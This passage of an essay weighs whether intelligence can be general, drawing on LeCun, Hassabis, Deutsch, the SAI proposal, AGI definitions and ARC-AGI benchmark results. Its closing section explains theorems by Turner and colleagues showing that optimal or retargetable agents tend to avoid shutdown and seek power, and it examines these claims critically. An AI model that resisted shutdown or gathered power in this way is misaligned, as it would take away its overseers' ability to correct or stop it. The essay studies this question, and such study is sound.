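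LeCun gives a better example in the same interview. Suppose a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles its million fibres in a fixed, random way. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, and signals from points close together in the world would now arrive far apart. A machine could learn this task, unlike the structureless functions. Describing the shuffle takes about 2.3 megabytes, less than many phone photos. A program could work it out from experience, because points that usually brighten and darken together were probably neighbours.

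LeCun's confidence in this thought experiment rests on anatomy, not on an experimental result. Goldblum and colleagues found that networks designed for images could still learn from tables in which neighbouring pixels were unrelated, which gives some reason for caution. If LeCun is right, the visual cortex is specialised in a sense that matters. It is less clear that the person is equally specialised, because a person could write a program to unscramble the picture.

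### Large, graded and not universal

François Chollet and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, disagreed in 2017 about a related question, whether an AI could improve itself explosively, but their later writings on human generality are fairly close. Chollet held in 2019 that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call limited generality a contradiction in terms, but it isn't one in ordinary English, since a general hospital doesn't treat every disease and a general store doesn't stock everything.

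Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare humans with other animals in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale swims miles below the surface, but neither would survive doing what the other does. People have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in machines they designed. Their distant ancestors rarely faced a harder engineering problem than making a spear, so people can't have inherited an instinct for building submarines.

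Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that human intelligence is not universal. They give the same example as LeCun, that nobody can play chess as well as the best programs within the time limits of the game. They treat generality as a matter of degree. Deep Blue could play only chess. The methods behind AlphaGo also produced excellent play at chess and Atari video games, so they were more general, though they still couldn't fetch milk from a shop.

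Yudkowsky and Soares suggest judging generality by how much a system learns rather than how much it knows, and compare two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can get anywhere and plan a detour in heavy traffic. Twenty places make 190 pairs, and Beth's single map covers all of them. They admit that they have no formal theory of what Beth has more of, and no way to count environments and challenges that would turn the idea into a definition.

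The submarine is evidence about humanity more than about any one person, because thousands of people built up the necessary knowledge over centuries and no individual could have done it alone. The LessWrong post also argues that humans are "very far from being general intelligences", because we would be hopeless at predicting a randomly chosen complicated Turing machine and so would score low on the scale behind AIXI. A commenter replies that nothing with limited computing power could predict such machines either, a problem that also affects LeCun's count. The commenter then asks why, if specialised minds are so much better, humans moved into chemical engineering and programming before evolution had produced any specialist for them. The author grants that humans are extremely successful, but attributes much of this to each generation building on the last.

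That correction is fair, but it doesn't explain why chimpanzees, which also live in groups and learn from each other, have not developed fields like chemical engineering. The human ability to add to a shared stock of knowledge about almost any subject is itself very general, even if each person contributes to only a small part of that stock.

### Approximate Turing machines

Hassabis defends generality without relying on this record, by arguing that brains and foundation models (the large AI models behind today's chatbots) are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. Turing showed that a single such machine can imitate any other if its tape starts with a description of that machine. A system that can do the same is called Turing universal, or Turing complete. Given enough time and memory, it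 can compute anything that any computer can.

A very simple machine can be universal. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky described one that has only heaps of pebbles and two kinds of instruction. One adds a pebble to a heap, and the other removes a pebble or, if the heap is empty, jumps to a different instruction. Two heaps are enough if the user encodes the input suitably. The *'computability' directory* on the writer Gwern's website lists a 2026 paper on building a Minsky machine inside Jira, which is task-tracking software, and a 2025 paper titled *Classical Billiards Can Compute*. Such a system needs only a memory that can grow, a next step that depends on what is in the memory, and a way to keep going.

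Nobody thinks that Jira is intelligent, and Minsky's machine shows one reason why. In theory this machine can do anything a supercomputer can, but simple operations can take it a huge number of steps. It stores three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* as one heap of 2^*a* × 3^*b* × 5^*c* pebbles and uses a second heap as working space. If each number is 10, the first heap contains about 590 trillion pebbles. To add one to *a*, the machine has to double the heap by removing the pebbles one at a time and adding two to the second heap for each. At one pebble a second, emptying the first heap would take about 19 million years.

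The other reason is that a universal machine needs a program. A new laptop is as universal as a computer can be, but it can't translate a letter until someone installs the software. Turing's proof shows that the machine can run any program it receives, but it doesn't cover where the program comes from, and learning is largely the process of finding one.

The General Problem Solver of the 1950s, which LeCun describes to Manyika, was an early attempt to close this gap. Its inventors, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, reasoned that if a program can search through possible solutions and check each one, it can solve any problem stated in that form. LeCun points out that the search usually takes far too long. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to compare, and with 20 cities he has about 6 × 10¹⁶. A method that applies to almost every problem in principle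 can therefore be too slow to solve most of the interesting ones.

Hassabis claims more than universality, since he says a general architecture can learn anything computable. Legg proved that no computable learner can do this from observation alone. A more modest claim is that such an architecture can learn any computable task given suitable examples or instruction. That may be true of people, but it doesn't follow from universality, which Jira also has. The same goes for AI models. A 2024 paper in the directory on the Turing completeness of prompting gives Hassabis's remark about foundation models some theoretical support, but what a model can learn in practice is a separate question.

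In *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability*, Walczak quotes Hassabis as saying that nobody has yet found anything non-computable in the universe, and objects that the word "computable" is doing "a ridiculous amount of hidden work". Even if Hassabis is right, a process can be computable although no one will ever find the program for it or have the resources to run it.

Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing two kinds of intelligence, and say that humans have neither universal competence nor universal learnability. They argue that even if the brain is approximately Turing complete, it has finite memory, time and attention, so it handles "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

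Hassabis had said "given enough time and memory", so this doesn't strictly contradict him. The critics question whether his claim is still interesting with that condition, and on this point they are right. Someone with enough paper could work through a chess program by hand and in theory play as well as it does, but they would run out of time in every real game.

But the "tiny sliver" comes from the same count of functions as before. Neither Hassabis's argument nor his critics' shows how general people are compared with anything else, because his relies on a property that office software also has and theirs relies on one that every finite object has.

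### Universal explainers and closed minds

The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger claim than Hassabis. People, he holds, are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood at all. The argument has roughly three premises:

1. A brain with enough external memory is a universal computer, so other minds can differ from ours only in speed and memory, which tools can supply.
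2. To understand something is to have a good explanation of it, and people find explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, a process that can take on any subject.
3. Everything in nature has an explanation that reason can reach. To declare some part of the world permanently beyond us is no better than believing in the supernatural.

If all three hold, no alien or machine could grasp something that a person could not eventually grasp too.

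As already described, the first premise is weak because being able to run every program doesn't mean being able to find the right one. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second. Physicists' ideas such as curved space and quantum superposition support it, because nothing in everyday experience suggests them. But a list of what people have explained contains only successes, so it can't show whether people have the blind spots LeCun describes.

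Legg's proof also implies that if the brain is computable, as Deutsch believes, then some computable sequence has a pattern that a person would never find just by watching it. The program that generates the sequence would have to contain something like a full description of the person's brain, so this is an exotic exception. The person might still understand the sequence if somebody explained how it was made. Deutsch's claim is therefore easier to defend if it is about what people can understand rather than what they can discover by themselves.

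The linguist Noam Chomsky disagrees, arguing that in humans, as in every organism, the inborn structure that makes some things easy to learn puts others out of reach. Rats can learn many mazes, but not one where the correct turn depends on prime numbers. Chomsky therefore distinguishes problems, which we can hope to solve, from mysteries, which we may never be able to solve.

The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it there. He thinks that brains produce consciousness by some natural process, but that we can't form the concepts needed to understand it. Introspection shows us our experiences and examining a brain shows us its neurons, but neither shows us what connects the two.

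McGinn's position is a good answer to the third premise. Prime numbers are not supernatural just because rats can't grasp them, so something could be beyond our understanding and still be an ordinary part of nature. Deutsch's side can reply that rats are the wrong comparison because people, unlike rats, can state the questions they fail to answer, write down partial answers and leave them for others to improve. On this view, our ancestors crossed a threshold, and no mind beyond it differs in kind from ours.

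Whether there is such a threshold is a factual question, but it is hard to test. Until someone solves a problem, we can't tell whether it is a permanent mystery or just unsolved. A good theory of consciousness would refute McGinn's view of consciousness, but no amount of failure would refute Deutsch, because he sets no deadline. The difference may not matter much for an individual. A person can take in only a few gigabytes in a lifetime, so nobody could finish reading an explanation whose shortest version is longer than that.

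### Words and facts

LeCun was right that much of his quarrel with Hassabis is about vocabulary. Neither believes that a finite system can learn everything, and Hassabis had conceded that any practical system must specialise to some degree. LeCun told Manyika that there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. In the LessWrong discussion *yann lecun on agi and ai safety*, one commenter points out that most people would call such a machine AGI. Another says that people can learn "anything not everything", which is close to what Hassabis means. This part of the dispute would disappear if everyone wrote "human-level" instead of "general", as LeCun would prefer.

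Other parts would remain because they don't depend on what anyone means by "general". These include LeCun's claim about the shuffled optic nerve and the claim that people learn a subject well only when they can turn it into something the brain already handles. Researchers could test the second claim by teaching people the same problem in two forms, as with the number game and noughts and crosses, and giving a machine the same amount of practice on both. The results would support LeCun's view if people fell far behind in the unfamiliar form and never caught up, and Hassabis's if they soon learned to translate one form into the other.

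The results might not support a single answer. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a paper from the University of California, Riverside, argues that general intelligence consists in being able to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of settings, rather than in a single capacity. On this view, two minds can each have a broad range of abilities, but different ones. A person can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice but can't learn to infer smoking habits from a retina, and a machine could have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Deciding which of them is more general would first require deciding how much each task counts.

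## What AI research should aim at

Anyone who sets a goal for AI research has to decide how much each task counts, even if they never state the decision. The choice affects what researchers measure, what funders pay for and which results people call progress.

The term "AGI" has already had this effect. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that some computer scientists adopted it around the turn of the century because they thought projects like Deep Blue had distracted the field from building broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time and now teaches ethics and technology, thinks the term also split researchers into those doing supposedly meaningful work and those wasting their time on narrow problems. Some of the narrow problems, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped AI advance.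 The goal has also changed to suit the technology. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world when machines kept failing to handle objects, and came to cover only what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

More recently, François Chollet's definition of intelligence has directed a good deal of work. Chollet based a series of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI, on it, and the ARC Prize Foundation pays teams whose programs solve them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 contest and that the top score on the second set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, was 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that 8,466 teams competed for nearly $1 million the next year and that the best score was 91.25%. Much of that effort would probably have gone elsewhere if Chollet had defined intelligence differently.

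### Three tests for a goal

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv think AGI is the wrong goal. They sort existing definitions of AGI by whether they concern doing or learning and by the scope of the tasks, and find three clusters. "Adaptive generalists" learn efficiently in open-ended environments, "cognitive mirrors" reproduce the range of human abilities, and "economic engines" do economically valuable work.

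They then apply three tests. A goal must be feasible, at least in theory. It must be consistent, so a definition that claims generality has to describe something that really is general. And it must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. Every definition in their table fails at least one test:

| What the definition asks for | Attributed to | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues | Not consistent |
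| Almost any cognitive task that humans can do | Hassabis | Not consistent |
| Efficient acquisition of skills | Chollet | Not consistent |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Morris and colleagues | Not consistent |
| The same, in the same words | OpenAI | Not assessable |
| A wide range of tasks at or above human level | Morris and colleagues | Not feasible |
| Achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Legg and Hutter | Not feasible |

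The charge of inconsistency rests on their view that human abilities are not general, so a definition modeled on those abilities cannot be general either. The charge of infeasibility rests on the No Free Lunch theorems and on the argument that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. OpenAI's definition fails the third test because examiners would need an ever-growing collection of benchmarks.

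Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a replacement. Such a system could adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and to useful tasks outside the human range. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They reason that fast learners need generic knowledge, so they favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and world models, which let it simulate the results of an action before taking it. SAI does not prescribe either. They reject the idea of a single best architecture and worry that the field has settled too early on large language models.

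### Applying the tests to the proposal

The consistency test is mostly about wording, since the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues would pass it if they had called their subject "human-level AI". Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and argue that the wording of a goal matters because people who believe humans are general will set out to copy them. Several definitions do take humans as their model, but that doesn't show that anyone built a worse system as a result.

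The verdicts on feasibility are too harsh. Legg and Hutter's scale gives every agent a score and sets no minimum. The argument about energy does rule out strong performance on every computable task, but it gives little reason to doubt strong performance on a long, finite list, because tasks can have requirements in common. Suppose each of 100 tasks takes ten hours to learn separately, but nine of those hours are spent on the same background knowledge. Learning all 100 together then takes 109 hours instead of 1,000. A human brain handles a fairly wide range of tasks on about 20 watts.

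SAI also has trouble with the third test. It covers any task humans can do, so confirming that a system had reached it would require the same ever-growing list that counted against OpenAI. Speed can be measured for a single task once someone has chosen the units. If one robot learns to sort parcels from 50 examples and a day of computing, and another needs 5,000 examples but only an hour, which is faster depends on whether the warehouse is short of examples or of time. Goldfeder and colleagues also advise against tying benchmarks to human performance, yet "exceed humans" is the first requirement in their definition.

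The larger gap is that they leave the meaning of "utility" open. They include the term to keep out an infinite supply of useless tasks and call the choice of its meaning "largely orthogonal" to their argument, but that choice can determine which of two systems is better. Suppose system A learns to design proteins in two days and to repair household appliances in 20, while system B takes ten days to learn each. If the two tasks count equally, B is ahead, with an average of ten days against 11. If protein design has 90% of the weight, A is ahead with 3.8. Utility sets the weights on tasks, as the reference machine does in the Legg-Hutter score. No learner can be the fastest at everything, so SAI needs a weighting of tasks as much as any definition of AGI does, and Legg and Hutter at least proposed a rule for choosing one.

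Their table also misattributes a definition. The sentence about economically valuable work comes from OpenAI's charter, but the table lists it a second time under Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who reject definitions based on economic value alone. The table faults the sentence for a different reason in each row. These verdicts don't contradict each other because, according to a note, some definitions have several faults and the table gives only one. Still, if the same words can fail for either reason depending on the row, the results of the tests depend a lot on the examiner's judgment.

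### Other targets that do without universality

Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that the definition closest to their own is Chollet's, which measures how efficiently a system acquires skills. The ARC Prize Foundation accordingly defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This standard is demanding, but it covers only skills humans can acquire and doesn't require the best possible performance.

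The foundation's latest test, ARC-AGI-3, shows how to score programs against such a definition. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain the format in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. A program faces an unfamiliar game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. It gets a list of permitted actions but isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by acting. Its score depends on how many actions it takes on each level compared with people seeing the game for the first time. It gets full marks if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

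To set the baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Humans can solve every game, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, though this doesn't mean that each person can. The standard is therefore a typical successful beginner, and a program could score 100% without ever finding the shortest solution.

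The score measures only one resource, experience. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. Each test run cost between $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity equivalent of a human brain costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. So Astra learns these games from less experience than people do, but almost certainly uses far more energy.

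Morris and colleagues offer more a way of describing systems than a test. The performance scale in their grid runs from "no AI" through "emerging", "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". It rates only what a system can do, not how it does it, which makes very different machines easy to compare. But as Scientific American points out, the scale doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many a system needs to count as general, or how to establish the human level. Until someone specifies these, two laboratories could correctly place the same model at different levels.

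Hendrycks and colleagues take a well-educated adult as the standard, which gives researchers a goal with a recognisable end point. But this standard leaves out everything that no adult can do. Goldfeder and colleagues have a good point here, because some of the most valuable uses of AI may be among those things. A system could meet the human standard and still be no help with a problem that people can't solve because their memory is limited.

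An economic target can be more concrete than the verdict on OpenAI suggests. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes two. In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's "Modern Turing Test" asks an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. But a concrete test may still go unused. When OpenAI released Astra, it highlighted Astra's score on the ARC games but gave no result on GDPval, a test of professional work (EconoTimes, 2026). The puzzle scores don't show whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

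### Who decides which tasks matter

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that no definition of AGI can be neutral, because intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept. Like "health", the word both describes something and approves of it. Someone who defines AGI by economic value assumes that other work, such as looking after one's own child, matters less. Someone who leaves out physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do without explaining why, ranks the mental above the physical and may influence which machines get built. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that any definition will carry values, but they object when companies and researchers present those values as technical decisions, and they want the people the technology will affect to have a say.

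This counts against making any one definition of AGI the field's main goal, and it applies equally to SAI, since "utility" is the same kind of choice. It is a weaker objection to measurement, because a hospital and a bank may want very different things from an AI system and still both find it useful to know how many examples the system needs to learn a new job.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has a different objection. She argues that no system could have all the abilities people group under general intelligence, because some of them conflict. Young children's minds are still changing fast, which makes them quick, flexible learners but poor long-term planners. Gopnik expects machines to face similar conflicts and calls AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

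A single mind may be unable to be both fully quick to learn and fully stable at the same time, but a family with children and adults has both abilities. Developers could similarly build a system that combines a part that learns quickly with a part that stays stable. Such a system could be good at many things, even though trade-offs of this kind prevent any system from being best at everything.

### Do specialists win?

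Goldfeder and colleagues use the same idea to recommend building specialized AI. Their slogan is that one AI should fold our proteins and a different one our laundry. They note that a generalist species has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. Machine learning has a counterpart called negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a model worse at another.

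A toy model with a single adjustable number shows how this happens. If the best value is 1 for one task and 3 for another, a shared model with the value 2 is wrong for both, while two separate models can each be right. If the best value is roughly the same for both tasks, the examples for one help with the other. This is why the commuter with only four trips on each bus route did better by pooling them. A large network has billions of adjustable numbers, so it can also reserve some of them for particular tasks. Whether training on many tasks helps or hurts therefore depends on how similar the tasks are, how much data each has and how many adjustable numbers the model has.

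Their main real-world example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which became far more accurate than earlier methods because its design and training were aimed at that one problem. They expect that no AI that also does other jobs could match such a specialist, "unless it internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending each question to a dedicated part of the network. This exception makes the claim very hard to refute, because if a general model beats a specialist, one can always say that it must contain a specialist. The claim then describes how a successful system is organised internally, and gives no reason to build or buy separate systems.

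*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed plan for specialised AI. It proposes "societies" of small language models, each an expert in one field and trained on structured knowledge, such as a map of how medical facts are related. To assess a new drug, a society might send one part of the question to a legal model and another to a biochemical one. Only the models it needs would run, which should save energy. But a general-purpose model has to receive the question, divide it up and combine the answers. Belova and colleagues say that such a society could approach the breadth of AGI. As a whole, it would be a general system with specialised parts, which is also how Goldfeder and colleagues describe large models that route each input to a subset of their parameters.

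So research should test whether a general model can do expert work as well as a system devoted to that work. The strongest evidence that it can comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, with the company's general-purpose AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These were among the most famous open problems in their fields, and no narrow theorem-proving program had solved either.

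The models also don't seem to have become narrower as they got better at mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a single model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems, and achieved leading results in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work.

Belova and colleagues can accept much of this. They argue that current models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, where people have already worked out rigorous concepts and a program can check the results. Protein design is a better test of their view, because a program can't determine from the text alone whether a design works. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests showed evidence of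 binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

Specialised biology models helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the result came from general and specialised systems working together. It also provides little evidence about AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of known proteins rather than designing new ones. Testing whether specialised systems are better at protein design would require the success rate of a purely specialised method on the same five targets, with similar effort. The targets need to be the same because how good an 11% success rate is depends on how hard they are.

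The ARC contests allow a comparison where at least the task is the same. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) scored 87.22% on the same leaderboard using a general language model with 176 billion parameters, about 2,300 times as many.

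Frieder adapted the model heavily, removing parts of the network and storing much of the rest at low precision so that it would fit on four modest graphics processors. Several copies then worked on each puzzle separately, writing and testing programs, and a further step inspected and revised their answers. One of the selected entries also used a version with extra training by trial and error. Frieder concludes that the result came from many choices working together rather than from any single component. The experience suggests that the best way to get a specialist is often to start with a generalist and narrow it down. But the two models differ so much in size that we can't tell from this how much of the gap is due to broad training.

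Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a language model's errors build up as it writes. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of getting 500 steps in a row right is 0.7%. This assumes that the model can't correct itself. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the language-model agents in Frieder's second entry made a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules, then wrote down which rules they had confirmed and which they had ruled out. They scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The games reward fast adaptation, which Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to measure, so language models have turned out to be much better at it than the argument about errors implies.

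### Jagged abilities

A single score for general intelligence is most useful if a system that does well on one test will also do well on others. This is often true of people, but Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that AI abilities are instead "jagged", with excellent results on some problems and surprising failures on others that look similar.

One of Mitchell's examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The answer is 190 because size doesn't matter, but a careless reader might subtract the five. All the models they tested did substantially worse on such questions. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may not make the same mistake.

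Newer evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in the spring of 2026. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's review of 160 recorded games, describes cases where a model dropped a correct idea or held on to a wrong one. In early July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the best score to 7.78%, but it could still hardly play puzzle games that members of the public finish in a few minutes. Yet according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

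OpenAI blamed the "harness", the software that connects a model to the test. Under the foundation's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. A chess player would be in a similar position if they had to leave after every move, forget everything and start again from their own notes. When OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories, its score tripled. Zeng and colleagues went further and had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%, with no change to the model itself. (They ran the weakest games a second time with a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, which accounts for some of the rise.)

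The gap between harnesses is still large for the newest models. In the table below, the adapter is a harness that uses each company's own tools for managing memory. The figures come from Faisal and from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Standard harness | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable is ahead of Astra with the standard harness and behind it with the adapter. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a fair comparison between companies and thinks a future AGI should cope with it. This is reasonable, but the human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, and in that respect the adapter gives the models conditions closer to those the humans had. A definition of AGI that refers to "a system" should specify whether the system includes the software around the model.

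Some models remain jagged in a way that a harness may not fully explain. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on ARC-AGI-2, with 83.9% and 81.7%, but on ARC-AGI-3 Sonnet scores 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. ARC Prize lists these scores without naming the harness, so a difference in setup could explain part of the gap. Still, anyone who had judged the two models by ARC-AGI-2 alone would have expected them to score about the same on the newer test.

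Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we should expect strange errors from a mind built so differently from ours. They discuss programs that label pictures, which can confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle when a photograph is altered too slightly for people to notice. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and others found that these programs respond consistently to real features of the data that people can't see, though critics have taken the errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. Optical illusions fool humans too, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel infer that neither a bizarre failure on one or a few tasks nor an excellent result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

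GPT-5.6 Sol's results support the first half of this. Someone who saw its score of 7.78% in July could have concluded that it couldn't learn unfamiliar games, and would have been largely wrong. But the words "on its own" matter, because Zeng and colleagues gave the model a method it had not come up with by itself, and needing that help is a weakness, as it would be in a person. Failures that persist across several setups and many kinds of task are good evidence that a system is narrower than it looks.

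When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the ARC Prize Foundation said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it kept to this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes Mike Knoop, who co-founded the prize, as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation plans to release a fourth test in early 2027, about creating new ideas instead of applying known ones. Introducing a new test each time AI masters the last is consistent with the foundation's stated purpose of measuring whatever gap remains between AI and people, though it can look like raising the standard after AI has met it.

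### Which targets the evidence favours

The ARC results are a reason to set separate targets for how quickly a system learns unfamiliar tasks and how well it performs familiar ones. Inkling 2 Small's results show that doing well on one kind of puzzle doesn't guarantee the ability to explore a new game. Both targets need a published list of tasks, a limit on resources and a description of the software around the model. Without these, the ranking of the leading models can reverse, as it did for Astra and Fable. Chollet's measure suits the learning target, and something like the scale from Morris and colleagues, with its tasks specified, suits the performance target.

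Learning speed deserves this weight only if much of the work we want from AI will be tasks nobody can list today. It hardly matters for a fixed job. A laboratory that will only ever need to predict protein shapes should choose the most accurate program, no matter how long it took to train or whether it can do anything else.

The SAI proposal recommends measuring adaptation and embracing specialisation. The first recommendation is better, and it doesn't depend on the second. Specialising would be right if most valuable tasks had so little in common that training on one didn't help with the others. The 2026 results in mathematics, programming and puzzles suggest the opposite, though in protein design the general models still relied on specialised ones. Success at puzzles and proofs is also little evidence about physical work, so the same AI could be bad at folding laundry.

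## What the two ideals do to expectations about safety

How people define general intelligence affects what they expect to go wrong with it. Many arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous describe an agent that always takes the best action for its goal, or one that outthinks people at everything. No one can build an agent that is the best in every environment, but that would mean there is little to fear only if the arguments depended on universality or optimality.

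### Why optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown

Some researchers expect a highly intelligent agent to gather resources and resist shutdown, because both would help with almost any goal. Others, including LeCun, have suggested that this fear comes from treating machines as if they had human instincts. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to clarify the dispute with a theorem that assumes an optimal policy but no instincts.

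Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the idea with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him and the game ends. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the agent controlling him values the three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, in some order. There are six possible orders:

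| Value of death | Value of cherry | Value of apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases, because two of the three outcomes require Pac-Man to stay alive. The agent doesn't have to value survival for its own sake. If there were 1,000 outcomes besides death, all with different values, death would be best in only one of every 1,001 cases.

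The theorem generalises this count to any environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. It concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the states where it ends up matter. Suppose the set of endings that one action can lead to contains a copy of another action's set, plus further endings. Then, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many rearrangements of them favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown is usually a single ending that the agent can't leave, while staying on keeps many others available. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from switching them off if they could.

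They also define power as the reward an agent could obtain from its present position, averaged over many possible goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose one of two states and stay in it can expect 2/3, and one with ten to choose from can expect 10/11.

Power in this sense can be harmless. For example, a robot keeps more options open by not smashing a vase. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal agents that plan far enough ahead would accumulate resources to everyone else's detriment.

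As in the No Free Lunch theorems, "most" needs to be read carefully here. The count treats every rearrangement of the rewards as equally important, but designers don't choose rewards at random. If a designer wanted Pac-Man to die and set the values accordingly, it wouldn't matter that four of the six orders favour survival. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad forms of power-seeking. That is plausible, since a reward for almost any useful job gives the agent a reason to stay switched on until the job is done, but the count doesn't establish this claim about useful jobs.

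### The same tendency without optimality

The theorem assumes optimal agents, but real agents are not optimal. Turner and Tadepalli therefore replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A way of making decisions has settings, such as the values in the table. It is retargetable from death to fruit if one fixed rearrangement of the settings makes it choose fruit whenever the original settings make it choose death. If there are *n* such rearrangements, and they never lead to the same settings, then at least *n* times as many settings favour fruit as favour death.

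An agent that always picks the most valuable outcome meets this condition. An agent with a dial numbered from 1 to 6 that chooses death only when the dial is at 1 also meets it, although the dial has nothing to do with optimality. An agent that picks one of the three endings at random trivially meets it and survives two times in three. An agent that chooses death whatever its settings does not meet it.

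"Seeking power" can mean very little here. The random agent survives only because more of the endings involve survival, and it would do nothing to stop someone who tried to switch it off. The tendency is dangerous only if an agent can also carry out the actions that would keep it running.

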